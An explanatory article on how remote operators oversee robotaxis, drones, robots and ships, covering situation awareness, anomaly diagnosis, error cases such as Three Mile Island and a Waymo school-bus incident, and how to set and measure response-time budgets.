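# Human oversight of autonomous systems in remote operation: workload, diagnostic accuracy and the NASA Task Load Index

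## What remote operators do and how their oversight is judged

In remote operation, a person monitors, advises or drives a machine from a distance. The machine may be a robotaxi, a delivery drone, a ship or a hospital robot. The person is the operator, whatever their job title, and usually works at a desk in a control room with no direct view of the machine.

Companies need remote operators because automated machines still run into situations that their designers did not foresee. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) describes a British trial in which a self-driving car stopped for a cloud of exhaust smoke that its sensors had registered as a solid object. Most drivers would have carried on. A remote operator can resolve such situations, but only by noticing the problem, identifying its cause correctly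 and responding in time. The quality of oversight is how reliably operators do this for the problems that matter. Most shifts pass without an accident, so the absence of one is weak evidence of good oversight, and the people who run control rooms have to judge it indirectly.

### Driving, assisting and monitoring

In remote driving, the operator does what a driver in the seat would do. Vay, a German company, runs a rental service in Las Vegas that uses remote drivers. DW's *German firm starts remote-driving car service in Las Vegas* (2024) covered the launch, and the service was still adding cars in May 2026, according to 105.7 Maxima's *Vay Grows Remote-Driving Rental Fleet to 175 Cars in Las Vegas* (2026). Vay's remote drivers handle the entire driving task, including the turn signals and windscreen wipers, according to the company's *Our teledriving first approach* (2024). They sit at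 a station with a car's steering wheel and pedals, facing screens that show the view all round the vehicle.

In remote assistance, the operator gives information or advice, and the machine keeps control of its own movement. Most American robotaxi and driverless truck companies describe their operations this way. Seven of them wrote to Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026, after he asked how their remote staff work. Interiano (2026), answering for the truck company Aurora in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compared its specialists to the dispatchers who advise human truckers. The specialists can help with an unusual road closure, for example. If nobody answers a request, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

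Remote monitoring means watching over machines that normally run without help. Wing (2022), a drone delivery company, compared its control rooms to an air traffic control centre. Flights run automatically, and pilots oversee many drones across large areas, responding only as needed. Dallas Innovates' *Wing’s New Remote Operations Center Is Air Traffic Control for Its Drones* reported that these pilots have no joysticks and receive no live video from the drones. According to DroneDJ, they monitor the weather, nearby air traffic and the health of the system. Other monitoring jobs rely almost entirely on video. Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) note in *Attune* that people who supervise several ground robots often face many camera feeds on a single screen. Some of these jobs require constant watching, and others only a response to alerts.

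A remote operator's job can combine advising and driving. Tesla wrote in its letter to Markey that its operators mainly advise, but that as a last resort they may drive a robotaxi directly at up to 10 mph. Terms also vary, so when reading about a new system it is safer to check who controls the vehicle's movement than to rely on the label. Mutzenich and colleagues, for example, use "remote assistance" for breakdown calls and passenger service, and put advice to the vehicle under "remote management".

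### How a Waymo request works

At the robotaxi company Waymo, remote agents each take whatever request for assistance comes next rather than watching particular cars. In *Advice, not control* (2026), the company reported that about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000.

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car approaching a construction site with cones in an unusual pattern. The car's software cannot determine which lane the cones close, so it sends a request. The car may slow down or stop, but it doesn't have to, because the software stays in control and keeps working on the problem while the request is open. Motional, another robotaxi company, described a more cautious process to Markey, in which the car typically comes to a safe stop and then sends a proposed plan for an agent to approve or change.

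Waymo's system matches the request to a free agent certified for that type of task. The simplest tasks are checking whether the cabin is empty or clean, and the harder ones involve finding a way around an obstacle. The agent opens live feeds from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the sensors have picked up, and can rewind the video to see how the scene developed. The agent then confirms which lane the cones close. In other cases, the agent may ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex ones, propose a path.

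The car treats the remote agent's answer as advice. Its software checks the answer against current sensor data, then follows it, delays it or discards it. In its letter to Markey, Waymo cited a car that waited to take a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it, then moved once the road had cleared. Meanwhile, the agent returns to a pool to await the next request, probably from a different car.

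Waymo says that the average time from request to advice is "a matter of seconds" and that its software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. These are the company's own claims, and they don't show how good the oversight is. Markey had asked for worst-case delays as well as averages, but Waymo gave no worst-case figures. It also withheld, as confidential, how often cars send requests and how often an answer changes what a car does. The certification firm TÜV SÜD audited the programme in 2025 and, according to Waymo, found that it follows industry guidance. That finding is evidence about training and procedure, but not about how often agents are right.

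The software's ability to reject advice is also a limited safeguard. Its sensors can detect a cyclist in the proposed path. But it sent the request about the cones because it could not interpret them, so it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer if the lane looks physically clear.

### What the operator has to work out

An anomaly is a state of the machine or its surroundings that departs from what is normal or expected and may need a human response. Detection is noticing the anomaly, and diagnosis is working out what is wrong and why. Mutzenich and colleagues illustrate the difference with a self-driving car that meets a crowd blocking the road. The crowd is easy to detect. A human driver might reasonably edge forward through people who are just slow to move, but would know not to if they had gathered around a casualty. The camera image could be much the same in both cases, so the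 right response depends on working out why the crowd is there.

How operators and machines divide detection and diagnosis varies with the job. A Waymo agent rarely has to detect the original problem, because the incoming request is the alert, and can spend the time on diagnosis. A Wing pilot watching weather and air traffic may have to do both, and a remote driver does both continuously. This division matters when judging oversight because, where the machine does the detecting, an anomaly it fails to flag may never reach a person.

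Diagnosis draws on situation awareness, which the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley defined in 1988 and divided into three levels:

- **Perception** is picking up what is present. The operator sees the crowd and, between the legs, someone lying on the road.
- **Comprehension** is understanding what it means. Someone is hurt, and these people are helping.
- **Projection** is anticipating what comes next. The crowd will stay for some time, and an ambulance will need the lane.

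Each level depends on the one before. An operator who never sees the person on the ground cannot anticipate the ambulance, and one who sees everything may still mistake the scene for a street party. For ordinary driving, Mutzenich and colleagues report that insurance documents cite failures to look, which are failures of perception, more often than any other cause.

Mental workload is the demand a task places on a person's limited capacity to attend, think and act. Every extra camera feed or map adds to it, because the operator has to take in the information and decide what to do about it. Too much work makes errors more likely. Too little could also make operators less vigilant, for example if they handle only a few requests in a shift. Mutzenich and colleagues raise this possibility for remote operators but do not test it.

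### What distance takes away

A remote operator lacks some of the information that a person at the scene gets without effort. Drivers judge depth partly from the way near objects move past faster than far ones. A forward camera feed weakens that cue, and poor image quality weakens it further. The operator also sees only where the cameras point, and can lose track of where that is. Mutzenich and colleagues describe a robot rescue competition in which one operator turned the robot's camera to look at something and forgot to turn it back. He believed he was looking straight ahead, but the camera was pointing 90 degrees to the left, and he drove the robot into the crowd.

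Remote operators may hear little or no sound from the vehicle. Vay's *How we make remote driving possible* explains that a microphone on the car sends street noise to the driver's headset, but even good audio competes with noise in the control room. The feel of motion is harder to replace. Ship handlers in rough seas often switch off the autopilot and steer by hand to feel the vessel move, which nobody can do from shore. Remote drivers find speed difficult to judge without the push of the seat or the vibration of the tyres. Some have described the work as driving "deaf" or like a game, and this detachment could dull their sense of risk.

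Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds between its cars and its American centres, and 250 milliseconds for centres abroad. A car at 30 mph covers about 3.4 metres in 250 milliseconds, which could prevent a remote driver from braking in time. The delay matters much less when an agent is answering a question about traffic cones, because the onboard software handles the steering and braking. Advice can still become outdated if the scene changes while the agent is thinking, which is one reason for the car to check it on arrival.

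Of the information a remote operator lacks, the recent history of the drive matters most for diagnosis. A driver in the seat has watched the last few minutes of road, but an operator who answers requests joins a scene already under way, often in an unfamiliar street, and has to build up awareness from nothing. Mutzenich and colleagues cite field trials with semi-autonomous vehicles on several kinds of terrain, where operators needed about 29 seconds to understand the situation when the vehicle reported that its planned route had failed. When the vehicle could not specify a cause, they needed 162 seconds on average. Those vehicles were not robotaxis, and the figures should not be used as targets for a city control room. But the large gap between them suggests that operators spend much of their time finding the cause.

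A remote operator may have camera views on every side, sensor data that a driver could not get by eye, and a recording of the moments before the request. This information can partly make up for not being in the vehicle, but it takes effort to absorb, so displaying it can also overload the operator.

### Judging the oversight

A hypothetical control room shows why this work is hard to judge. A company runs 40 small delivery vehicles around a city, and four operators handle their requests for help. When a vehicle's software cannot determine how to proceed, the vehicle stops and sends camera images with a proposed plan. The operator approves the plan, suggests another or holds the vehicle in place until a field worker arrives. The operators receive 60 requests an hour, 15 each. The proposed plan is safe in 54 of them and unsafe in the other six, perhaps because the gap beside a parked lorry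 is too narrow or because what looks like roadworks is a police cordon.

Four measures can describe how operators are doing. Diagnostic accuracy is how often their judgement of the situation or its cause matches the truth, with misses and false alarms counted separately. Completion time runs from the alert or request to the finished response. Operators often rate their own mental workload, for instance on the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) questionnaire. Situation awareness is what the operator has perceived, understood and anticipated about the scene.

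In letters to Senator Markey, Waymo wrote that it measures agents on "correctness and handling time", and Motional wrote that it looks at successful completion and the time taken to connect and resolve a request. Waymo also has a wellness programme that assesses cognitive overload. None of the seven companies mentioned testing operators' situation awareness on the job.

Suppose one operator in the delivery control room approves every plan without looking. Nine answers in ten are right, completion time is two seconds, and the workload is close to nothing. Yet this operator misses every unsafe plan, about three in two hours. Counting misses separately would reveal the problem, which a single accuracy percentage does not. But even a full count of misses covers only the requests that vehicles sent, and leaves out any hazard the software drove past without flagging. It also does not show whether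 a correct answer came in time to help.

A more careful colleague studies each scene for four minutes and catches every unsafe plan. At that pace, fifteen requests fill the whole hour, so when two arrive close together, the second vehicle has to wait, possibly while blocking a bus lane. This operator ranks best in the room on accuracy alone but worst on completion time alone, where the operator who never looks ranks first.

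Workload ratings are even harder to interpret alone. An operator might report low workload because they are skilled and have a well-designed screen, or because they have not noticed a police cordon. One who reports high workload might be struggling, or might be working hard and getting the answers right. Situation awareness comes closer to explaining why an answer was right or wrong, but an operator can understand a scene perfectly and still choose a bad route, or choose a good one only after an ambulance has had to stop.

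## How an operator diagnoses an anomaly

Suppose one of the control room's 40 delivery vehicles stops behind a lorry on a narrow street and sends a plan to pass it on the left. The operator who takes the request has not been watching this vehicle and has to work out why the lorry is there before deciding whether the plan is safe.

An operator diagnoses an anomaly in six steps: noticing that something needs attention, getting oriented, forming a first explanation, testing it, choosing a response and checking the result. In practice the steps overlap. A failed test sends the operator back to look again, and an experienced operator may get from noticing to a response in a few seconds. Separating the steps still helps when reviewing a wrong answer, because an operator who never saw oncoming traffic needs different help from one who saw it and misjudged it.

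### The six steps

In this example, the vehicle's request alerts the operator to the problem. An operator who watches camera feeds without alerts has to notice problems unaided, which is hardest when nothing looks wrong. A stopped robot is easier to notice on a screen than one driving steadily in the wrong direction.

To get oriented, an operator has to work out where the vehicle is, what it was trying to do and what is around it. Mutzenich and colleagues cite an experiment in which people watched videos of a three-lane road and then reproduced the positions of the traffic. They needed between 7 and 20 seconds of video to reproduce the positions, and 20 seconds or more to judge how fast other cars were going relative to their own. An operator who responds after a brief look may therefore know where the other vehicles are but not their relative speeds.

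Operators often think of an explanation before they have finished looking. Here, the operator might think that the lorry driver has stopped to make a delivery. Some vehicles send an explanation with the request, which saved operators a lot of time in the field trials described earlier. But the operator then starts from the software's explanation, which may be wrong.

To test an explanation, the operator works out what else should be true and looks for it. If the lorry driver is making a delivery, the rear doors are probably open and other traffic is going round. If the lorry is waiting in a queue, its brake lights are probably on and there are more vehicles in front of it, so passing it would leave the autonomous delivery vehicle stranded in the oncoming lane. The operator needs evidence that distinguishes the two explanations. The lorry is stationary in both cases, so watching it stand still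 for longer doesn't help.

How much the operator needs to know before choosing a response depends on what the diagnosis is for. In *Diagnostic reasoning in action*, the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen distinguished diagnosis that aims to explain a failure from diagnosis that aims to compensate for it, repair it or punish someone for it. A remote operator mostly needs to compensate, whereas a technician sent to repair a vehicle has to find out what is wrong with it. If the lorry might be in a queue or broken down, and holding the vehicle back is right in both cases, the operator can do so without finding out which.

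The operator checks an explanation by watching whether the vehicle and its surroundings behave as it predicted. This is difficult where agents take whatever request comes next, as Waymo's do. An agent who moves on at once may never learn that an answer was wrong unless someone reviews it later.

Knowing these steps doesn't make someone good at them. *Knowledge and strategies in diagnostic skill* presents a framework for technical diagnosis that separates the overall goals of the task from the local strategies for meeting each goal and from knowledge of the domain. Training in the general procedure would do little for an operator who knows that an explanation needs testing but doesn't think to rewind the video to see when the lorry stopped. It would also do little for one who rewinds the video but doesn't realise that a lowered tail lift means the driver is unloading.

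### Recognising a familiar pattern

Experienced people often arrive at an explanation and a response together, without comparing alternatives. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) found this among officers who command firefighters at the scene of a fire, and reported it in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*. They asked 26 officers, who had served for 23 years on average, to each recount a difficult and unusual incident from beginning to end. They then reconstructed timelines of the incidents and identified 156 points at which an officer could have acted differently.

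At more than 80% of these points, the officer recognised the type of situation and took the usual action for it. At fewer than 12%, the researchers found evidence of an officer comparing two or more options. They called their account of this the recognition-primed decision model.

According to ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)*, once people recognise a situation, they know which cues matter, which goals are realistic, what should happen next and what to do. If events don't match their expectations, they reassess and look for more information. They may also imagine carrying out the action, and change it if they foresee a bad outcome. A delivery operator might recognise an unloading lorry from its tail lift, imagine the delivery vehicle edging past, realise it would clip the lorry's mirror, and hold the vehicle back.

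The study relies on officers' memories of their own thinking, which are imperfect evidence. The officers rarely saw themselves as choosing between options, so the researchers had to infer many of the alternatives. The interviewers did look first for signs of deliberate comparison and asked about other ways of deciding only when they found none, which makes it less likely that they led the officers towards the study's conclusion. But interviews about remembered fires are poor evidence of how often quick recognition was correct.

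Recognition fails when a rare situation looks like a common one. An operator who has seen many slow-moving crowds may treat a crowd gathered around a casualty as another of these. Recognition also fails when the operator's experience is too narrow. Most plans that reach the delivery control room are safe, so on shift operators mostly learn what a safe plan looks like. They learn little from the few unsafe plans they see if nobody tells them which of those they approved.

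Fire officers had better conditions for learning than remote operators do, because they were at the scene and could often see within minutes whether an action had worked. Remote operators have a partial view and may leave before the outcome is known, so years in a control room could make them faster without making them more accurate.

### Searching for the cause

When no familiar pattern fits, the operator has to search for the cause. Rasmussen, who worked at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, studied how technicians and plant operators do this. He distinguished between symptomatic search, which uses the symptoms, and topographic search, which traces the structure of the system.

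In a symptomatic search, the operator looks for a fault that would produce the symptoms. They might remember one, look it up in a table, or suppose a fault and work out what symptoms it would cause. For example, if a hospital robot moves freely along corridors but stops at every doorway, a table of known faults might link this behaviour to a dirty side sensor, which makes doorways appear narrower than they are. The lookup is quick, but it only works if somebody has already connected the fault to its symptoms. A new fault won't be in the table, and two faults together may produce symptoms that match neither.

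In a topographic search, the operator goes through the system part by part, comparing each part with how it should normally behave. With the hospital robot, the operator might start with the camera image. If it shows a clear doorway, the operator checks whether the doorway also looks clear in the 3D picture that the software builds from the sensors, then whether the software has planned a route through it, and then whether the wheels have received a command to move. The fault probably lies just before the first check that fails.

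An operator can trace a fault without having seen it before, but needs to know how the system normally behaves and to have readings from inside it. An interface that shows only a camera image and a stationary robot doesn't provide those readings. Tracing a fault is also slower than recognizing a familiar one, and one false reading can mislead the operator.

Most of this work comes from process control rooms, such as those of chemical plants and power stations. *The use of mass and energy balances for observation* (1980), a progress report from Risø, describes a form of topographic search for such plants. It relies on the fact that mass and energy cannot disappear. If the readings show more water entering a section of pipework than leaving it, and the section isn't filling up, either it has a leak or one of the readings is wrong. The method is meant to cover unforeseen failures and several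 failures at once, which tables of symptoms handle badly. But the report only proposes the method and gives no evidence that operators who use it find faults sooner.

Much less research covers how operators of remote vehicles find the cause of an anomaly, but the search strategies carry over, at least for faults inside the machine or its data link. Research in production and transport industries has also found that skilled troubleshooters develop general strategies that others can learn and that work on unfamiliar faults. The risk of overload carries over too. By the 1980s, operators of a large process plant could have as many as 1,500 variables to observe every few seconds, and a single fault could set off many alarms.

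Other features of plant work don't transfer to remote operation. Plant operators can study a fixed design, and they follow the plant's condition through a whole shift. A remote operator often joins partway through a situation, and has no design drawing that shows where the lorries on a street should be. The operator can use topographic search to check whether the vehicle's sensors are working, but has to rely mostly on recognition, and on testing one explanation against another, to work out why a crowd has gathered.

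### How diagnosis goes wrong

Several typical errors occurred together in the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A relief valve in the reactor's cooling system opened as intended but then stuck open, and cooling water escaped. The operators believed the valve had closed because of an indicator light, but the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Another instrument showed a high water level, so they concluded that the system held too much water and cut back the emergency cooling when the reactor needed more of it.

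The reactor operators had fixed on their first explanation. Other readings pointed to a leak, but more than two hours passed before anyone closed a backup valve and stopped it. By then the reactor core was already suffering serious damage. People who make this error often see the contrary evidence but fit it to what they already believe. In the delivery control room, an operator who has decided that the lorry is unloading might see a line of cars in front of it and assume that they are parked.

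Operators can also miss evidence because it is outside their current view. At Three Mile Island, the gauges for the tank where the escaping water first collected were behind the main control panels, out of sight from the operators' usual positions. A remote operator who has enlarged the front camera to measure the gap beside a lorry may not see a cyclist coming up from behind. Operators may also miss evidence from before the request. If the lorry pulled up ten seconds earlier, its driver could be about to move off, but a live picture won't show when it stopped.

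Operators can also mistake several faults for one. The Three Mile Island operators discovered after about eight minutes that closed valves were blocking the emergency water supply to the steam generators. They corrected this fault, but the relief valve was still open. Similarly, the picture from a delivery robot might freeze because its mobile connection has dropped. The operator restores the connection and closes the request, but the robot still doesn't move because it is also wedged against a kerb. Operators can test for this by checking whether the fault explains every symptom and whether all the symptoms go away once it is fixed.

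In remote assistance, operators can make the mistake of accepting the question's framing, which is less of a risk in a plant. Suppose the delivery vehicle's request reads, "Is there room to pass on the left?" The operator measures the gap and correctly answers yes, but the vehicle still shouldn't go, because the lorry is part of a police cordon and the street beyond it is closed. Designers write these questions for the problems they expect, so the questions are unlikely to cover a situation they didn't foresee. Narrow questions get quick answers and do no harm on most requests, but operators need permission and enough time to answer a different question from the one on the screen.

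### Experience and the timing of help

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) tested how experience affects the decision to step in. At CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, 27 staff and doctoral students from the agency and Monash University supervised a simulated robot as it explored four tunnels. Eleven were novices, 11 had some knowledge of robotics or AI, and five had substantial experience.

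Participants watched a 3D map and the robot's camera feeds. When they thought the robot was in difficulty, they could place a waypoint, a spot on the map for it to drive to, but only once per tunnel. Until then everyone saw the same recording, so the researchers could compare their timing directly. The researchers compared each intervention with a reference point 10 seconds after the robot became stuck at a planned location. They then continued the simulation from each waypoint to see how much more ground the robot covered.

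Novices intervened earliest, usually at an obvious sign of trouble such as the robot stopping. The intermediate and experienced groups waited until closer to the reference point because they knew the robot might free itself. One intermediate participant described giving it 10 to 20 seconds to do so. Waiting seems to have helped, since the robot covered significantly more ground after these two groups intervened than it did without help, whereas there was no significant difference after novices intervened.

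Timing was only part of the reason. Experienced participants tended to point the robot away from whatever had stopped it, while in one scenario novices and intermediates sent it into a narrow tunnel where it would struggle. The novices had noticed the anomaly early, but they seem not to have understood why the robot had stopped or what it would do next.

In another scenario, the robot ran into no serious difficulty until late in the mission, when it headed back along a tunnel it had already explored instead of taking a shorter, unexplored one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this. The robot did better alone here than with human help, so many of the interventions apparently interrupted it when it was managing well.

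The participants' confidence was a poor guide to their skill and to whose interventions helped. Among the 19 who rated their confidence, novices averaged 7.0 out of 10, experienced participants 6.8, and the intermediate group only 4.2.

Most participants preferred a robot that explicitly requests help to one that leaves them to decide when to step in. The preference was stronger among novices, but the effect of expertise was not statistically significant. No robot in the experiment requested help, so participants were saying what they thought they would like, and the result doesn't show that requests improve recovery.

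These findings are a reason to test operators on when they intervene as well as on what they do, but the exact differences are uncertain. Only five participants were experienced, and the researchers grouped participants by experience afterwards, based on self-reports. The main statistical tests also appear to treat the 108 trials as independent, although each person contributed four, which would make the differences between groups look more certain than they are.

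### The Austin school bus

In January 2026, a Waymo agent gave a wrong answer that is now part of a federal investigation. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, describes the sequence of events in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a westbound school bus stopped in the right-hand lane of a street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required other drivers to stop and stay stopped. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.

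A Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by on the eastbound side, and then an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car set off and passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car behind followed, and there was no collision.

The agent's answer was wrong, and the car moved after receiving it. It is not known why the agent gave that answer. The NTSB called its account preliminary and said that it had not yet determined the probable cause, so the headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstated the board's findings. The board's page still carried that description in September 2026, and the board does not appear to have published a final report by early December.

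The NTSB's account leaves out most of what someone would need to diagnose the agent's error, including how many requests the agent had handled that morning, how long the answer took and what was on the screen. The three westbound cars drove between the Waymo car and the bus, so they could have briefly blocked the view. The Waymo car was also facing east soon after sunrise, and glare might have hidden the flashing lights. Both explanations are guesses, and testing them would require the images the agent saw.

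Even the answer "No" is ambiguous, because the question had two parts. The agent might have mistaken the school bus for an ordinary bus, or recognised it but missed its signals. The agent might also have looked at the wrong vehicle or pressed the wrong button. Asking about the bus and its signals separately would at least have shown which part the agent got wrong.

The agent was asked the right question, and a correct answer should have kept the car where it was. Other drivers may have influenced the answer more than the question's framing did. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, reported for Reuters that the passing cars prompted the question. The NTSB page gives the order of events but makes no such link. If Shepardson's account is right, the same illegal driving that made the software doubt the bus's signals could also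 have misled the agent, making the agent a weaker check than the arrangement relies on.

Waymo had already corrected a different fault involving school buses. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, some cars stopped for a school bus and then set off again because the software had determined that they might be in the bus's way. Waymo finished updating all 3,067 affected vehicles on 17 November 2025, nearly two months before the Austin incident. The earlier fault therefore doesn't readily explain what happened in January, when the car waited, sent a question and received a wrong answer. But the software also accepted that answer, and the NTSB has not explained how the software weighed the answer against what the sensors detected.

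The cars have continued to pass school buses. In November 2026 the NHTSA began examining whether the software fix had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and will look for the causes of the later incidents. It is unclear how many of them involved a remote agent, so the Austin case can't show whether agents often misread school buses or one person did so once.

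## Setting the time an operator has to respond

A correct diagnosis doesn't help if it arrives too late. The time budget is the period between an alert and the last moment when a response still helps. Whoever sets up a control room has to compare this budget with the time operators need, including for the hardest requests, and change something if operators need more time than the budget allows.

### Time available and time needed

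Suppose one of the delivery vehicles is travelling at 5 metres per second, about 11 mph, when its software flags an obstruction 305 metres ahead that it can't interpret. The vehicle needs the last 5 metres to brake, so the operator has 60 seconds to answer. If the software flags it at 155 metres, the operator has 30 seconds.

The time needed runs from the same alert and has five parts. The figures here are invented.

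| Part | Ordinary request | Difficult request |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission delay, both ways | 1 s | 2 s |
| Waiting for a free operator | 0 s | 15 s |
| Orientation | 8 s | 20 s |
| Diagnosis | 8 s | 30 s |
| Action | 3 s | 5 s |
| Total | 20 s | 72 s |

Transmission is usually the smallest part, since the delays Waymo reported to Senator Markey are well under a second each way. Waiting depends on how many vehicles need help at once. Action includes the time the operator takes to enter the answer and the time the vehicle takes to start following it, which can be much longer for a ship than for a car.

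The parts of the response time tend to lengthen together. A confusing scene slows both orientation and diagnosis, and it keeps the next vehicle waiting. Adding up the average for each part therefore poorly estimates how long a bad case takes, and it is better to time the whole interval. A company that starts timing when an operator opens the request leaves out the wait and part of the transmission delay.

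Ship captains offer a rough real-world comparison, because junior officers call them to the bridge when something goes wrong. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (2025), in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, surveyed 47 captains about these calls. For their most stressful call, the captains recalled needing an average of 3.1 minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation, out of an average of 8.1 minutes available. When asked how long they generally needed in an emergency, however, captains gave times of up to 10 minutes, which is longer than the average time available. More experienced captains did not report shorter times.

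These figures come from memory and include the walk to the bridge, which a remote operator at a desk doesn't have to make. The handover may use up some of the time this saves. In the most stressful calls, 27 of 37 captains found the officer's briefing effective, but only 18 found the bridge alarms effective. An operator ashore may have only the automated messages.

### Why the slow responses matter most

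Response times are usually skewed, because operators cannot respond much faster than the typical time but sometimes take several times as long. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, often describes this pattern reasonably well.

If the delivery operators' response times are lognormal, with a median of 20 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the natural log scale, the average is about 23 seconds, but operators would still often miss a 30-second limit. The share of late answers depends on how many standard deviations the limit is above the median on the log scale, which is ln(limit/median)/0.5. For a 30-second limit this is 0.81, and about 21% of a normal distribution lies above that point. For a 60-second limit it is 2.2, which leaves about 1.4% late. With 60 requests an hour, operators would miss a 30-second limit about 12 times an hour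 and a 60-second limit less than once.

A second control room has a shorter median response time than the first, at 15 seconds, and a shorter average, at about 21 seconds. But its times vary more, with a log standard deviation of 0.8, and about 4% of its responses take more than 60 seconds, three times the share in the first room. A manager who compared only averages would therefore choose the room where responses more often take over 60 seconds.

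Slow answers are also hard to measure because they are rare. If 1.4% of answers are late, a test with 100 requests has about a one-in-four chance of containing no late answers. The real tail may be longer than the lognormal curve predicts, because dropped connections and operators who have stepped away from the desk cause delays that don't follow the same pattern as ordinary slow diagnoses. It makes sense to record these cases rather than discard them as outliers.

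### The nuclear industry's table

Safety engineers in the nuclear industry have long estimated how the chance of a failed diagnosis falls with time. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann of Sandia National Laboratories published the best-known estimates in their 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The handbook describes the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). One of its tables gives the chance that a control room team has still not correctly diagnosed a single abnormal event at various times after the alarm.

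| Time since the alarm | Chance of no correct diagnosis |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 (certain) |
| 10 minutes | 1 in 10 |
| 20 minutes | 1 in 100 |
| 30 minutes | 1 in 1,000 |
| 60 minutes | 1 in 10,000 |
| About a day | 1 in 100,000 |

These values are expert judgement, because serious nuclear accidents are too rare to supply counts of timed diagnoses. The handbook gives them an uncertainty of a factor of ten in either direction for 10 to 30 minutes, and a factor of thirty for an hour or more.

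The table describes several trained people working together, with alarms and procedures written for their plant. A remote operator often works alone and may have only seconds to respond. Changing the table's minutes to seconds would have no basis, since nobody measured the shape of the curve. Cheng, Veitch and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* that most methods for estimating human error come from process industries such as nuclear power and don't account for operators who switch between supervising a machine and controlling it.

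The table's format is still useful. A control room can build its own version by giving operators realistic problems and recording what share remains unsolved after 10, 20, 30 and 60 seconds.

### Twenty seconds or sixty

An experiment at a Norwegian shore control laboratory comes closer to remote operation. In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) asked 32 people, half of them licensed navigators and half gamers, to supervise simulated vessels. Each participant had to intervene twice. The automation detected the first critical event and handed over control, but the participant had to detect the second and take over.

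The researchers varied the time available (20 or 60 seconds), the number of vessels (one or three) and whether the participant had a decision support system. Less time, more vessels and no decision support each made performance worse. Navigators did no better than gamers. Monitoring for 30 minutes rather than 5 affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance.

Cheng and colleagues analysed collision data from the same laboratory experiment. The simulated vessels were small passenger ferries crossing a canal in Trondheim, and the time available ran from the appearance of the hazard to the collision. This is how often participants took control before a collision:

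| Condition | 20 seconds | 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One ferry, with a warning | 100% | 100% |
| One ferry, no warning | 75% | 100% |
| Three ferries, with a warning | 75% | 100% |
| Three ferries, no warning | 0% | 100% |

With 60 seconds to respond, every participant took over in time, whereas the nuclear table gives a failure probability of 1 at one minute. With 20 seconds, some participants failed to take over in time when they had extra ferries to oversee or received no warning, and all of them failed when both conditions applied. Without a warning, participants had to use part of the 20 seconds to notice the problem. A company that gives each operator more vehicles could therefore miss the harm if it tests only situations with plenty of time.

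The 32 participants made two interventions each, so the percentages are based on at most eight trials each, on average. The 0% is therefore cause for concern but not a reliable estimate. Participants with three ferries also had heavier boat traffic to watch, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty came from the ferries themselves.

An operator could also take over in time but do it poorly. Cheng and colleagues counted a takeover as adequate only if the ferry was still further from both approaching boats than the combined length of the two vessels. Using a statistical model, they estimated the chance of an adequate takeover at 69% when operators had 60 seconds to respond and 20% when they had 20 seconds.

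Sixty seconds was enough to avoid late takeovers on a canal where boats move at about 5 knots, but it isn't a standard for other vehicles. Twenty seconds also looks short for highly automated inland vessels. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites early results indicating that takeovers on these vessels can be expected to take longer than that, even in simplified scenarios.

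### What a shorter limit does to accuracy

A tighter time limit makes some answers late, and it also leads operators to respond faster and make more mistakes. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off. When accuracy is plotted against response time, it stays near chance until the person has taken in some useful information, then climbs steeply and levels off.

A common way to write the curve is:

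accuracy = ceiling − (ceiling − chance) × e^(−(t − d)/s)

Here t is the time spent, d is the delay before accuracy starts to rise, and s sets how slowly it rises. Suppose operators have to say whether a plan is safe, so that guessing gives 50% accuracy. Their maximum accuracy is 95%, d is 5 seconds and s is 10 seconds. Accuracy is then about 78% at 15 seconds, 89% at 25 seconds and 93% at 35 seconds. It rises much more between 15 and 25 seconds than between 25 and 35, and after about a minute, more time adds almost nothing.

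If a lorry hides a police cordon from every camera, looking for longer won't help the operator. Only more information, such as a second vehicle's view, can raise the maximum accuracy. A clearer display could help operators reach a given accuracy sooner, which is as useful as giving them more time.

In face matching, where people decide whether two photographs show the same person, accuracy rises with viewing time and then levels off. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) cites a study in which people scored about 60% after seeing the faces for 0.2 seconds, close to 90% after 2 seconds, and no better with unlimited time. The point at which accuracy levels off depends on the task, so a control room needs its own measurements.

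A company can't work out how a time limit affects accuracy from ordinary shift records. Operators spend longer on difficult requests, so the slowest answers in the records may also be the least accurate, and someone could wrongly conclude that haste improves accuracy. To measure the effect, the company has to give operators similar problems with different time limits and compare the results.

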